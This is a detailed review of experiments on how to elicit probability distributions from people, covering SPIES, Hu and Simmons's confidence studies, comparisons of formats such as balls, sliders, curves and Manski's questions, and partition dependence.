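Goldstein and Rothschild proposed a study in which participants would first draw the distribution and then state its mean and percentiles. The researcher could compare these answers with the mean and percentiles computed from the same person's drawing.

Suppose a participant draws the set in the table above perfectly and then says that its mean is 5. She evidently knows the distribution, so she must have made her mistake in summarizing it. Suppose instead that she says 3.4, while people who never drew anything say 5. Drawing would then have helped her recall or organize what she saw, and an analyst could ask her for the mean afterward instead of computing it from the drawing. But if the drawing stayed on the screen, participants could count the balls, and the test would partly measure their patience for counting.

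No published study appears to have tested this. The closest evidence on the second step, summarizing a distribution, comes from Kröger and Pierrot, whose participants mostly gave sensible summaries of distributions they were shown. But they had not drawn the distributions themselves, and they were asked for a best guess, not a mean or a 90th percentile. Hu and Simmons (2023) studied whether giving a distribution changes people's confidence in their predictions, but the predictions were about sports games and other people's preferences, for which no correct distribution was available.

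### Later experiments with known answers

No exact replication of the ball experiment appears to have been published. The original researchers, Rothschild and Goldstein, worked with Teschner on a follow-up, *A Competition Among New Methods For Eliciting Probability Distributions*, which compared the traditional method with seven graphical tools. The most complicated tools took less time than the traditional method and gave more accurate results, both for individuals and for groups. This is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation.

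The closest independent test comes from health research at the University of York, and its results were less favorable to drawing. Bojke and colleagues (2021), in *Supplementary material 2*, describe a computer game in which students treated imaginary patients. On each clinic day, the student chose one of two pills for between 6 and 13 patients and then saw how many recovered. After the last day, students estimated the proportion of all patients who would recover with the better pill. Because each student had seen only a limited number of patients, this proportion was still uncertain, so the right answer was a distribution, which the researchers could calculate from what the student had seen. They preferred this to questions about facts such as the distance to Mars, where it is hard to tell whether an error lies in what people believe or in how they report it.

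Students reported their beliefs in two ways. One was to state the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the other was to place a fixed number of chips in bins. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers and compared it with the correct distribution. *Supplementary material 3* gives the results for 72 students. In one version of the game, they saw 10 clinic days with a varying recovery rate, and in the other they saw 25 days with a steady rate.

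| Version of the game | Method | Average error of the mean, in percentage points | Standard deviation as a multiple of the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days, varying rate | Percentiles | 9.6 | 0.59 |
| 10 days, varying rate | Chips in bins | 8.8 | 0.52 |
| 25 days, steady rate | Percentiles | 5.5 | 4.66 |
| 25 days, steady rate | Chips in bins | 5.7 | 3.72 |

The means were about equally accurate with both methods. With both, the spread was too narrow in the first version and far too wide in the second, where students did not become nearly as certain as 25 days of steady results would justify. Placing chips produced narrower distributions in both versions, which made the spread less accurate in the first and more accurate in the second. On the experiment's main measure, overall divergence from the correct distribution, chips did worse on average in the first version, though how clear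 the difference was depended on the statistical model. In the second version, the two methods did about equally well.

Training may explain part of the contrast with the ball experiment. The York students attended a session in person for up to two hours, received training, and earned more for accurate answers. They had much less reason to misunderstand a percentile question than someone spending a few minutes on an online task. Neither method in the York experiment asked students for the mean, so the researchers calculated it in both cases, and the comparison cannot show whether a calculated mean is more accurate than a stated one.

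A smaller experiment adds little because it did not include direct estimates. Barrera-Causil, Correa and Marmolejo-Ramos (2019), in *Experimental Investigation on the Elicitation of Subjective Distributions*, showed 33 students a rapid sequence of numbers and images. The students then estimated the percentage of items that were the number one, either through a series of bets or by marking a graph. Both methods produced full distributions, and the average estimates, 73% and 71%, did not differ significantly. The paper gives the true figure as 77%, but it describes the sequence as ten ones, ten twos and six images, which makes the share of ones 38% and the share of all numbers 77%.

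Other experiments raise doubts about how much of a distribution people remember. On average, participants in the ball experiment reproduced the general shape of all six sets, though they included slightly too many low numbers in the flat one. But each set was either flat or had a single peak, so someone who remembered only the rough center and spread of the numbers could have drawn something close.

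*How effective is incidental learning of the shape of probability distributions?* (Tran, Vul and Pashler, 2017) tested a harder shape. Students played a game in which they clicked on 180 targets that appeared along a line, mostly in two clusters. They then had to click 180 positions of their own that resembled the originals. Their answers showed no sign of two clusters, and a second group that knew about the test in advance did no better. Students noticed the clusters only when the researchers removed every target outside them. In that version, 23 out of 30 students reproduced the true pattern to a measurable degree, compared with 10 and 9 out of 30 in the earlier versions. But the students clicked one position at a time, and a tool that displayed the growing distribution might have helped them.

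Mason, Szollosi and Newell (2025), in *Learning the lie of the land*, found much the same in five experiments with 580 adults. Participants reproduced a distribution accurately only when its pattern was very clear or when they had extra cues, such as a different color for numbers from the peaks. Even when each peak had its own color, participants' cumulative probabilities were off by an average of 15 to 16 percentage points at the point of greatest mismatch (*Supplementary Materials*). Rewards made no difference to participants' accuracy.

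Mason and colleagues conclude that people learn simple rules about the most noticeable features of what they see, and do not spontaneously form a picture of the whole distribution. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally know the distribution accurately and only need a better way to express it. A few remembered features may be enough to draw a simple distribution well, but when the shape is complicated, a form that requires a probability for every bin may lead people to fill in details they never learned.

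## Does giving a distribution reduce overconfidence?

When people fill in a distribution, the ranges computed from it are usually wider than the ranges people state directly, and they contain the truth more often. But filling in a distribution also tends to make people slightly more confident in their best guess. Researchers disagree about which result better reflects what people believe.

Unlike the participants in the ball experiment, forecasters have seldom just seen the distribution they are describing, and the ranges they give are usually too narrow. SPIES is the best-known attempt to correct this by asking people to assign probabilities to bins.

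### How SPIES turns bins into a range

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) introduced the method in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*. The respondent enters a probability for each bin in a set that covers every possible value, and she cannot continue until the probabilities add up to 100%. Haran and colleagues reasoned that people who state a range often fail to think of extreme values. A form that lists those values forces people to consider them, even if they then enter 0%.

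The analyst computes the range afterward. Suppose a respondent forecasts the high temperature on a day next month (the numbers are invented):

| High temperature (°F) | 50–59 | 60–69 | 70–79 | 80–89 | 90–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 15% | 45% | 25% | 10% | 5% |

The analyst starts with the most probable bin, the 60s, and keeps adding whichever neighboring bin has more probability. The 70s bring the total to 70% and the 50s bring it to 85%. Adding the whole 80s bin would bring it to 95%, so the analyst adds only half. The 90% range is therefore 50 to 85°F. Cutting 5% from each end, as in the earlier rain example, would give about 53 to 90°F. Haran and colleagues chose their rule because it uses as few bins as possible, to avoid exaggerating the range's width.

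### Higher hit rates in three experiments

In the first experiment, each participant forecast the temperature in several formats, in random order. In the second, 24 people stated a range and 92 used SPIES. In the third, participants estimated when 16 US presidents were first elected, using SPIES for half and stating ranges for the rest.

| Experiment | What people estimated | Hit rate of stated 90% ranges | Hit rate of derived 90% ranges | Average width, stated | Average width, derived |
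|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (103 people) | High temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 74% | 88% | 24°F | 32°F |
| 2 (116 people) | High temperature in Washington, DC in a month | 29% | 74% | not given | 33°F with ten-degree bins |
| 3 (334 people) | Years of presidents' first elections | 54% | 77% | 18 years | 36 years |

The ranges derived from SPIES were more inclusive, but their midpoints were not significantly closer to the truth in any of the three experiments.

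Participants in the first experiment also gave 5th and 95th percentiles in two separate questions. These ranges had the same 74% hit rate as the ordinary stated ranges, although they averaged 33°F wide, about the same as the derived ranges. Haran and colleagues point out that eight of these percentile ranges reached extreme temperatures and raised the average, so most were probably narrower than 33°F.

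The paper's claim that SPIES sometimes eliminates overprecision rests on the first experiment, where the 88% hit rate was statistically indistinguishable from 90%. But everyone forecast roughly the same few days, when the high was between 67 and 73°F. A heat wave could have made most of the ranges miss, whichever method produced them. The third experiment is a better test of calibration because the answers were spread over a century. In that experiment, the hit rate for the derived ranges was 13 percentage points short of 90%.

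The derived ranges were also twice as wide as the stated ranges, which could outweigh the benefit of the extra hits. The paper gives no score that combines width and misses, but the interval score allows a rough comparison. It adds 18 points for the 18 extra years of width and 20 points for each year of a miss, and lower scores are better. The derived ranges avoided a miss on about 23% of the questions, so they would have scored better if those misses had averaged more than about four years. That seems likely, since people were often unsure of the decade.

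### Does a wider range mean less confidence?

Hu and Simmons object in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* that the form itself may widen the ranges. A person who sees nine bins may feel expected to put some probability in most of them, including those she considers impossible. The range calculated from her answers then widens, although her beliefs have not changed.

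A very small amount of stray probability can do this. Suppose a respondent is certain that the high will be in the 60s or 70s, so her true 90% range is less than 20°F wide. She gives 3% to each of the other seven bins on the form, which leaves 79% for the 60s and 70s. To reach 90%, the analyst has to add almost four of the 3% bins, which makes the derived range about 57°F wide.

Coarse bins can also widen a range. Someone who knows that John F. Kennedy won in 1960 can state a range of a single year, but the SPIES form in the third experiment allowed no range narrower than a decade.

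Hu and Simmons later found some evidence for their suspicion. In two studies, they had one group of participants tick every bin that might contain the answer and then, on the next page, give probabilities. In the first study 62% of this group put probability in a bin they had not ticked, and in the second 65% did. The objection predicts this result, but so does Haran and colleagues' explanation that the bins make people take seriously values they had just dismissed. We would also need to know how much probability went into the unticked bins, since a fraction of a percent would hardly affect the range.

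Other results suggest that stray probability is limited. In the second SPIES experiment, some forms covered about 100°F and others about 200°F. Among participants with ten-degree bins, those with the shorter form used 5.1 bins on average and those with the longer form used 4.6. People did not fill extra bins just because they were there, although the groups were small and the extra bins were for absurd temperatures. In the ball experiment, the derived 80% ranges covered about 82% of the true distribution. If participants had scattered many balls because they felt obliged to, those ranges should have been much too wide.

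In the second SPIES experiment, however, finer bins produced narrower ranges. People given more bins used more of them, but not enough to make up for the smaller size of each bin.

### Asking everyone the same question

Hu and Simmons wanted a measure of confidence that did not depend on the response format. In most of their studies, participants first gave a best guess about an upcoming football or basketball game or about other participants' preferences (for example, the percentage who prefer Thanksgiving to Christmas). The researchers then randomly assigned them to fill in bins, state a 90% range, or do neither. Everyone then rated their confidence in the guess from 1 to 9 and estimated the percentage chance that it was close to the truth, usually defined as within 5 points.

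They ran ten studies with about 11,000 people and registered their plans for each one in advance. They expected the bins to lower confidence.

In Study 3, the largest, 1,816 participants predicted preferences. Some guessed before filling in bins or stating a range, and others guessed afterward.

- People who only guessed gave themselves a 47% chance of being within 5 percentage points.
- People who also stated a 90% range said 49% if they guessed first and 48% if they guessed last.
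- People who also filled in bins said 51% if they guessed first and 52% if they guessed last.

Only 22% to 26% of the guesses in each group were that close, so all the groups were far too confident, and the bins slightly increased their overconfidence. The order of the tasks did not significantly change this effect, which is evidence against the idea that people use the bins only to justify a guess they have already made.

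Study 3 also directly tested whether filling in a distribution first improves the best guess, and found no improvement. Neither group that filled in bins had a significantly different average error from the people who only guessed. Guesses made after giving a distribution or a range were 0.76 percentage points less accurate than guesses made before, but this difference was barely significant, and one of the groups that guessed first happened to guess unusually well even before the tasks diverged. These results are for stated guesses, so they don't show whether a mean or median computed from the bins would have been more accurate.

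Nine of the ten studies included a group that only guessed. Compared with that group, people who filled in bins gave significantly higher confidence ratings in seven studies and significantly higher percentages in five. Neither measure was significantly lower for the bin group in any of the nine.

The effect was small and it has several qualifications:

- It was largest for the first prediction a person made and usually shrank over the next few.
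- In Study 2, participants could bet a 20-cent bonus on their guess. Those who had filled in bins were somewhat more willing to bet, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.
- In an extra study that Hu and Simmons left out of the main paper because its questions confused people, the bins lowered confidence ratings slightly compared with guessing alone.
- The participants were online recruits, so the studies say little about experts.

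The earlier finding about ranges also mostly held up. In their *Supplementary Materials*, Hu and Simmons compare derived with stated 90% ranges in six studies, including the confusing one. The derived ranges were wider in four studies, about the same in one and narrower in one. In Study 3, derived ranges averaged 41 percentage points and stated ranges averaged 37. People who gave distributions therefore seemed less confident when judged by the width of their ranges, but more confident by another measure.

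Both exceptions involved football scores. Hu and Simmons suggest that the highest and lowest bins capped the derived ranges. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they had trimmed the stated ranges to the same limits. The bins for football scores were only 6 points wide, which may have contributed.

### Does the effect carry over to later answers?

One of Haran and colleagues' results came from comparing answers in the same format. In their third experiment, people who used SPIES for the first eight presidents then stated ranges for the other eight. Those ranges averaged 21 years, compared with 16 for people who had started with ranges. If the bins had only changed how people reported their beliefs, the effect should have disappeared once people stopped using them.

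But the wider ranges also came later in the quiz, and people might have lost confidence as they struggled with the questions about presidents. Haran and colleagues found that ranges did not widen within each set of eight, but Hu and Simmons consider this check inconclusive and ran a new test with 1,915 people. Everyone made a best guess about other participants' preferences, half filled in bins, and then everyone stated a 90% range for the same question. The ranges averaged 29.3 percentage points for people who had filled in bins and 29.5 for those who had not.

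The new study used different questions and looked for an effect on the same question, while the original looked for one on later questions after eight rounds of practice, so it was not an exact replication. But if the bins had made people take more values seriously, the effect should have been easiest to see in the range they stated a moment later. The new study is the stronger evidence because it had nearly six times as many participants, and the carryover effect now looks doubtful.

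The new study also shows how much the format matters. When people filled in bins, the ranges derived from their answers were 39.7 points wide, but the ranges they then stated for the same question were 29.3 points wide. Hu and Simmons's objection would explain this gap, because the bins could have led people to assign probability they didn't mean to. But the ball experiment showed that people state ranges badly even when they know the distribution well, so the stated range could just as easily be the one that misrepresents their beliefs.

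### What made people more confident?

Hu and Simmons next tested other ways of drawing attention to alternatives. In Studies 6 and 7, some participants gave second-best and third-best guesses as well as a best guess, which raised their confidence ratings. In Study 8, rating how surprised they would be if the answer fell in each bin had no significant effect on participants' confidence. Ticking the bins that might contain the answer lowered confidence ratings by 0.23 on the nine-point scale, a barely statistically significant difference.

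The people who ticked bins saw the same bins as those who gave probabilities, so Hu and Simmons suspected that assigning probabilities, rather than seeing the bins, raised confidence. They tested this in Studies 9 and 10, which asked about basketball scores. The table shows the change in people's stated chance of being within 5 points, compared with people who only guessed.

| Task | Study 9 | Study 10 |
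|---|---|---|
| Ticked the possible bins | +2.7 (not significant) | +1.7 (not significant) |
| Gave each bin a probability | +5.4 | +5.2 |
| Ticked the possible bins, then gave probabilities | +5.3 | +4.7 |

Hu and Simmons's explanation is that people put most of the probability near their guess, notice this, and conclude that their guess was right. In every study they checked, most participants put over half the probability in the three bins nearest their guess, and those who put more there were generally more confident. This correlation is weak evidence for the explanation, since confident people would concentrate their probability anyway. The experimental comparison in Studies 9 and 10 is better evidence that assigning probabilities affects confidence, but it doesn't show why.

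In two smaller studies, Hu and Simmons asked the same people how confident they were before and after they used the bins. Most did not change their answer. The rest split about evenly between becoming more and less confident, and average confidence did not change significantly. Some who became more confident wrote that the bins had shown them their guess was reasonable, while some who became less confident said they had noticed possibilities they had overlooked. People may have repeated their first answer to be consistent, which would hide a small effect.

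### The bins were less overconfident than the people

In most of Hu and Simmons's studies, the bins were about as wide as the margin that counted as close. The probability in the bin containing a person's guess is therefore a rough derived estimate of the chance that the guess was close. Using the tables in their supplement, we can also compare this estimate with the chance the same people stated and with how often they were right.

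| Study | Stated chance, guess only | Stated chance, after filling in bins | Probability in the bin with the guess | Guesses that were close, after filling in bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, guess first | 47% | 51% | 35% | 23% |
| 3, bins first | 47% | 52% | 31% | 23% |
| 4, version with a 5-point margin | 51% | 51% | 29% | 17% |
| 5, moderate answers | 50% | 54% | 34% | 29% |
| 5, extreme answers | 74% | 78% | 60% | 59% |
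| 6 | 49% | 51% | 37% | 27% |
| 7 | 47% | 50% | 32% | 26% |
| 8 | 50% | 52% | 37% | 19% |
| 9 | 57% | 62% | 47% | 35% |
| 10 | 56% | 61% | 43% | 42% |

In every row, the chance computed from people's bins was more accurate than the chance they stated. On average, people said they had a 56% chance of being close, their bins implied 39%, and they were close 30% of the time. The computed chance was also lower, and more accurate, than the chance stated by people who never saw any bins.

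The comparison is approximate because the bins were not centered on the guesses, and people may have imagined the probability as bunched around the guess. Stray probability in distant bins would also lower the derived figure, for the reason Hu and Simmons give. But the gap is large, probably in part because the bins had to add up to 100%. A person who wants to put 51% near her guess must put less in the other bins, a tradeoff she doesn't have to make when she answers a separate question about her chances.

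This suggests that analysts should use the bins to compute the chance that an estimate is close to the true value, rather than ask people how confident they feel after filling them in.

### People leave out their own ignorance

Even derived estimates were overconfident in these studies. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*. They asked people about quantities that vary from case to case, such as the commute of a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia, and compared the answers with census and temperature data.

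A good answer accounts for two kinds of uncertainty. Commutes differ (aleatory uncertainty), and the respondent doesn't know how they differ (epistemic uncertainty). Suppose she believes that the two most common bins are 15–29 minutes and 30–44 minutes, and that one holds 40% of workers and the other 20%, but she can't tell which is which. If both possibilities are equally likely, she should give each bin 30%, which makes her answer flatter than either distribution she thinks the city might have.

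Soll and colleagues measured how concentrated each distribution was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every bin has the same probability and 1 if a single bin has all of it. In their first experiment, 594 people estimated distributions of commutes, education, home prices, incomes and temperatures. Their distributions had an average coefficient of 0.435, close to the 0.404 of the real ones. But people often favored the wrong bins, so to be well calibrated they needed to spread their probability more evenly, with a coefficient of 0.238. On average, they gave their favored bins about 10 percentage points too much probability.

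Telling people the median made their distributions more accurate, but not more concentrated. In the second experiment, with 672 people, the researchers revealed the most common bin for some questions but not for others. Even when they gave this help for three questions and then took it away, people did not spread their probabilities more widely to compensate.

In the third experiment, one group estimated what share of cases fell in the most common of five bins, whichever bin that was. Another group picked the bin they thought was most common and estimated the chance that a random case would fall in it. The second group's estimates should have been lower, because they might have picked the wrong bin, but the groups averaged 42% and 41%. The first group's average was about right, since the true share was 41%, while the second group's was far too high, because only 28% of cases fell in the bins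 they had picked.

People took some account of their ignorance. Those who were unsure they had picked the right bin gave lower probabilities, as they should. But those who were very sure gave higher probabilities than others estimated for the most common bin, which even complete certainty about the bin would not justify. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them. The published version of the paper (2024) includes a fourth experiment and reaches the same overall conclusion.

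These experiments had no group that stated ranges directly, so they can't show whether using bins works better. They do help explain why derived ranges did better in some studies than in others. Participants in the ball experiment had little ignorance to account for, and the Pittsburgh residents had lived through the local weather. But uncertainty about when Calvin Coolidge was first elected comes almost entirely from ignorance, and the derived ranges for presidents contained the truth only 77% of the time.

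### Later research

Neither Haran nor Moore appears to have published a direct reply to Hu and Simmons. The closest work is a dissertation that Moore supervised, Campbell's *Elicitations of Confidence* (2024), which used questions with two possible answers, such as which of two pictures contained more dots. Some participants divided their confidence between both answers, and others picked one and then rated their confidence in it. Over seven studies, dividing confidence made participants more confident in their favored answer on average, contrary to what the SPIES research would suggest.

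In one study of 247 students, average confidence was 71% among those who divided their confidence between two answers and 55% among those who picked an answer first. The two groups were right about equally often, 79% and 83% of the time, so here the higher confidence was closer to actual accuracy. Much of the gap arose because 31% of the ratings in the second group were below 50%, which makes no sense for the likelier of two answers. People who divided their confidence could not make this mistake, because one of two shares must be at least 50%. When Campbell removed these ratings, the difference between the formats disappeared in three of the four preregistered studies. A response format can thus raise measured confidence mechanically. Hu and Simmons suspect a similar mechanical effect in SPIES, where the format would lower confidence.

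Moore still uses distributions to measure certainty. In *Overconfidence in people and LLMs*, Moore (2026) plans to compare people with language models and to count a distribution as overprecise if it has less spread than the true one. This test is lenient by the reasoning of Soll and colleagues, who include Moore, because a respondent whose distribution has the right spread but is centered on the wrong value would pass it and still be overconfident.

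### What would settle the dispute?

The two sides measure different parts of a distribution. The width of a 90% range depends on how far out the last few percent of probability lie, and the chance of being within 5 points depends on how much probability lies near the guess. Both can rise if people take probability from the values in between, so the results are compatible. The disagreement is over whether the small probabilities people enter in distant bins reflect what they believe.

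Hu and Simmons argue that ranges are a poor measure of confidence. In Study 2, people's willingness to bet on their guess correlated 0.28 with their confidence ratings and stated chances, but only −0.05 with the width of stated ranges and −0.11 with the width of derived ones. But the comparison favors Hu and Simmons's own measures, the ratings and stated chances, because the bet was on exactly the event that those questions described. A poster by Li (2024) also reports that different measures of precision correlate less than they should. It would be unwise to treat any one of them as a person's true confidence.

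A fairer test would ask every group the same question about the extremes, such as how likely a football team is to score fewer than 10 points or more than 40. If filling in bins makes people take such scores more seriously, those who filled them in should give higher probabilities than those who only guessed. The groups should give about the same probabilities if people just put a little in each bin because it is there.

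Researchers could also use cash prizes to test whether people mean the small probabilities they give. Someone who gives a bin 3% should prefer winning a prize if the answer falls in that bin to having a 1% chance of winning the same prize in a lottery. If she chooses the lottery, she probably didn't mean the 3%.

An analyst who only wants accurate ranges needs a different comparison, because a range can be useful even if it is wide for the wrong reason. Stretching everyone's stated ranges by a fixed factor, chosen from past questions, would also raise the hit rate and take respondents no extra time. If derived ranges had better interval scores than these stretched ranges on new questions, that would show the bins capture differences in uncertainty between questions, rather than only widening every range.

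## Which way of asking for a distribution works best?

No format has been the most accurate in every comparison. Sliders do well with seven bins and badly with thirty, balls have usually beaten sliders, and in one large online experiment five short questions beat balls. Formats that use bins also bias people toward giving every bin the same probability, so the analyst's choice of bins can change the mean and the tail probabilities she later computes.

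### What the respondent sees

| Format | What the respondent does |
|---|---|
| Text boxes | Types a percentage for each bin |
| Sliders | Drags one slider for each bin |
| Balls in bins | Clicks to stack a fixed number of balls, often 100, in columns |
| Click-and-drag curve | Places a few points on a chart and moves them around, while the program joins them with lines |
| Three-handle curve | Starts with a bell-shaped curve, moves it with one handle and stretches its sides with the other two |
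| Probabilities at fixed values | Answers questions such as "How likely is inflation to be above 4%?" |
| Values at fixed probabilities | Answers questions such as "What value is inflation equally likely to be above or below?" |
| Point predictions under different penalties | Gives one estimate for when guessing too high costs more, one for equal costs, and one for when guessing too low costs more |
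| Repeated choices | Says which of two ranges is more likely, again and again, until they seem equally likely |

The first five formats give the analyst a probability for every bin; if the format uses a drawn curve, the program divides it into bins. The others give her a few points on the distribution, and she fills in the rest. The penalty format gets percentiles without mentioning probability, because each penalty makes a different percentile the best answer.

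### Curves, sliders and balls

Crosetto and de Haan used their copying task to compare four of these tools among 372 online workers. They scored each copy as 100% minus the gap between copy and target, summed over the bins. Over 24 screens, the click-and-drag curve averaged 61%, sliders 49%, the three-handle curve 47% and text boxes 43%. The number of bins and the time allowed also had a large effect, which this ranking doesn't show. The table averages results over the four shapes participants copied.

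| Bins and time | Click-and-drag | Sliders | Text boxes | Three-handle curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 bins, 45 seconds | 72% | 80% | 76% | 49% |
| 15 bins, 45 seconds | 68% | 67% | 55% | 47% |
| 30 bins, 45 seconds | 58% | 35% | 25% | 50% |
| 7 bins, 15 seconds | 65% | 61% | 53% | 47% |
| 30 bins, 15 seconds | 46% | 16% | 15% | 45% |

With seven bins and 45 seconds, sliders beat the click-and-drag curve on all four shapes. Everyone saw those screens first, so some people may still have been learning the less familiar tool. The curve won overall because of the screens with many bins or little time. People can't set 30 sliders properly in 15 seconds, but they can draw a curve in a few clicks however many bins there are. The curve's advantage would probably be much smaller, if there is any, in a survey with ten bins and no deadline. The task was also to copy a picture, which suits a drawing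 tool, and people may not think of their own beliefs as pictures.

With the three-handle curve, which imitates the tool on Metaculus, participants could earn some money by leaving the starting curve unchanged. On average, they made little or no effort on 11 of the 24 screens, compared with one screen for click-and-drag.

Participants also used their tool to forecast New York City's high temperature on the Fourth of July, two weeks away, which turned out to be 85°F. The means computed from their distributions averaged 85.0°F for sliders, 86.0°F for text boxes, 87.6°F for click-and-drag and 89.6°F for the three-handle curve. But the click-and-drag distributions had the best average score under a proper scoring rule. Slider and text box users often put a lot of probability on the wrong temperatures, but their errors went in both directions and canceled out in the group mean. Participants forecast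 only one day, and a hotter day would have reversed the ranking of the means.

In *What Is The Best Way to Elicit Belief Distributions?*, Hu and Simmons tested balls, which Crosetto and de Haan did not, in six preregistered studies with 9,653 people. In five of the studies, participants saw a set of numbers, such as the fuel economy of 50 cars or the danceability scores of 50 songs, and then reproduced its distribution with either balls or sliders. The sixth used general knowledge questions and measured how much probability people gave to the bin with the right answer.

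Balls were usually more accurate than sliders, except in a few cases where most of the true values were at the low end. Slider users were more likely to start with the first bin and tended to put too much probability in the low bins. Hu and Simmons think this explains the pattern, since the error did little harm when most of the true values were low. Their poster summarizing the studies recommends balls, all else equal. Its text reports no effect sizes, so the advantage could be too small to matter to someone whose survey software only has sliders.

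### A few questions instead of a row of bins

Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2021), in *Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys*, compared balls with four sets of verbal questions. About 3,600 online workers watched 100 results of imaginary local elections, each for half a second. The results came from one of four distributions, which were symmetric or lopsided, and narrow or wide. Each participant then answered in one format:

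- Two groups gave the most likely result and the chances of a result below and above two fixed values. These were 40% and 60% of the vote for one group, and 45% and 55% for the other.
- One group gave the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, then saw the four ranges these implied and could revise them.
- One group gave the most likely result, a lower bound and an upper bound, and then the chance of a result beyond each bound. The economist Charles Manski proposed this format.
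- One group placed 100 balls in bins.

The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each group's answers and measured its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, which is zero for a perfect match and grows as the two distributions differ more. The last column shows the mean of each group's curve for the narrow, lopsided distribution, whose true mean was 66.7% of the vote.

| Format | Divergence, total for the four distributions | Implied mean |
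|---|---|---|
| Own bounds, then probabilities (Manski) | 0.28 | 66.6% |
| Three percentiles, with revision | 0.65 | 64.0% |
| Balls in bins | 0.91 | 60.2% |
| Probabilities at 40% and 60% | 1.31 | 65.7% |
| Probabilities at 45% and 55% | 1.48 | 66.7% |

The two formats that did worst on the whole distribution gave good means here. They did worst because they made people look far too uncertain. The balls format gave the least accurate means, pulling them toward the middle of the scale, and also made the spread too large. For the wide, symmetric distribution, the balls implied a standard deviation of about 9.4 percentage points, compared with a true value of 6.4.

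This seems to contradict Goldstein and Rothschild's experiment, in which balls easily beat percentile questions. But their participants answered seven percentile questions with no chance to revise, while the ball format gave them one column for each possible value. Leemann and colleagues also helped the verbal formats by fitting curves from the same family that had generated the election results. The curves already had the right general shape, so a few numbers were enough to complete them. Someone who asks about next year's inflation doesn't know the right family. And if a respondent expects either a low value or a high one but nothing in between, five numbers can't show that, as Leemann and colleagues acknowledge.

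Manski's questions still look like a good choice for a short survey about a quantity with one likely region. They need no special software and took a median of 170 seconds, compared with 199 for balls, although this difference was not statistically significant.

The poor results for probabilities at fixed values conflict with a 2008 decision analysis experiment. In one condition, the researchers fixed a probability, displayed it on a wheel, and looked for the matching value. In the other, they fixed the value and looked for its probability. Fixing the value worked slightly but consistently better. The answers were more accurate and more often in a logical order, the procedure was a little faster, and most participants preferred it.

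The choice of values probably explains much of the conflict. In the lopsided elections, almost no results fell below 40%, so the analyst learned very little from one of the two probability questions. Fixed values work well when they fall within the range where the respondent is uncertain, but an analyst who doesn't know what people believe can easily choose values outside it.

Eyting and Schmidt designed their penalty format to avoid this problem. In a study of 282 students, they compared it with a format that used four fixed bins. The students estimated quantities such as the sum of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen and a past temperature in Frankfurt. They answered once, received a weak or strong hint, and answered again. A strong hint might reveal six of the ten dice.

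Neither format was consistently better. Before the hint, they were about equally accurate, except that bins were more accurate for the dots, probably because the bin edges suggested a plausible number. The strong hint improved the medians and 75th percentiles more in the penalty format than in the bin format. It also made the penalty answers 5 to 20 percentage points more consistent with a later choice between a fixed payment and the uncertain outcome. Students took an average of 96 seconds to fill in the bins the first time and were 25% faster with the penalty format, though they had to give only three numbers instead of four.

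### Splitting a bin raises its total

Suppose a form lists "6 to 9%" inflation as one bin, and another form lists 6 to 7, 7 to 8 and 8 to 9% separately. The total for 6 to 9% should be the same on both. In practice people give more to the three bins than to the one, a bias known as partition dependence. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, builds on work by Fox and Clemen (2005) and others, who argued that probability judgments depend on how the possibilities are divided up. He models a reported probability as a mixture of what the person believes and an equal split across the bins:

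Reported probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × (bins in the range / all bins)

The weight w is 0 for someone who reports her belief exactly and 1 for someone who gives every bin the same probability.

Suppose a respondent believes that inflation has a 20% chance of being between 0 and 3%, a 50% chance of being between 3 and 6%, and a 30% chance of being between 6 and 9%, with the probability spread evenly within each range. Her answers give a weight of w = 0.2 to an equal split across the bins and 0.8 to her beliefs. Two forms each have five bins, but the first splits the lowest range into three and the second splits the highest into three. For inflation of 6 to 9%, she reports a probability of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 1/5 = 28% on the first form and 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 3/5 = 36% on the second.

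| | 0–3% | 3–6% | 6–9% | Derived mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she believes | 20% | 50% | 30% | 4.80% |
| Form with bins 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–6, 6–9 | 28% | 44% | 28% | 4.50% |
| Form with bins 0–3, 3–6, 6–7, 7–8, 8–9 | 20% | 44% | 36% | 4.98% |

The choice of form changes her derived mean by almost half a percentage point and her chance of high inflation by eight points, even though her beliefs are the same. The effect on the mean is proportional to the weight w, so at w = 0.4 it would be almost a full point.

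Zihlmann estimated the weight in four settings by randomly varying the layout. In the first three, he paid people in a way that rewarded accurate reports.

| What people estimated | Layout with a smaller share of bins | Layout with a larger share of bins | Estimated w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a computer had picked urn A (104 people) | 1 of 3 bins: 45.6% | 1 of 2 bins: 50.0% | 0.26 |
| Chance of ranking first in a group of four (101 people) | 1 of 4 bins: 21.6% | 1 of 2 bins: 37.7% | 0.64 |
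| Chance of two of the three possible results in World Cup matches (415 bettors) | 1 of 2 bins: 54.1% | 2 of 3 bins: 61.6% | 0.45 |
| Chance of inflation between −2% and 2% in Germany (2,477 people) | 2 of 10 bins: 5.67% | 6 of 14 bins: 8.65% | 0.13 |

In the match between Serbia and Switzerland, bettors gave "Serbia wins or draw" an average of 40% when it was a single line on the betting slip. When a Serbian win and a draw had separate lines, the two added up to 53%.

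The layout of the question about rank affected whether people looked overconfident. The average chance of ranking first in a group of four has to be 25%. People who divided 100% between "first" and "not first" looked overconfident, while those who gave a probability for each rank did not.

The German data come from a June 2022 survey by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The estimated weight was smaller than in the other settings, but the layout still raised the reported chance of low inflation by half. Inflation was 7.9% at the time, so an outcome between −2% and 2% was very unlikely. Tail probabilities like this one are especially exposed to the bias because a small pull toward equal probabilities can change them by a large proportion.

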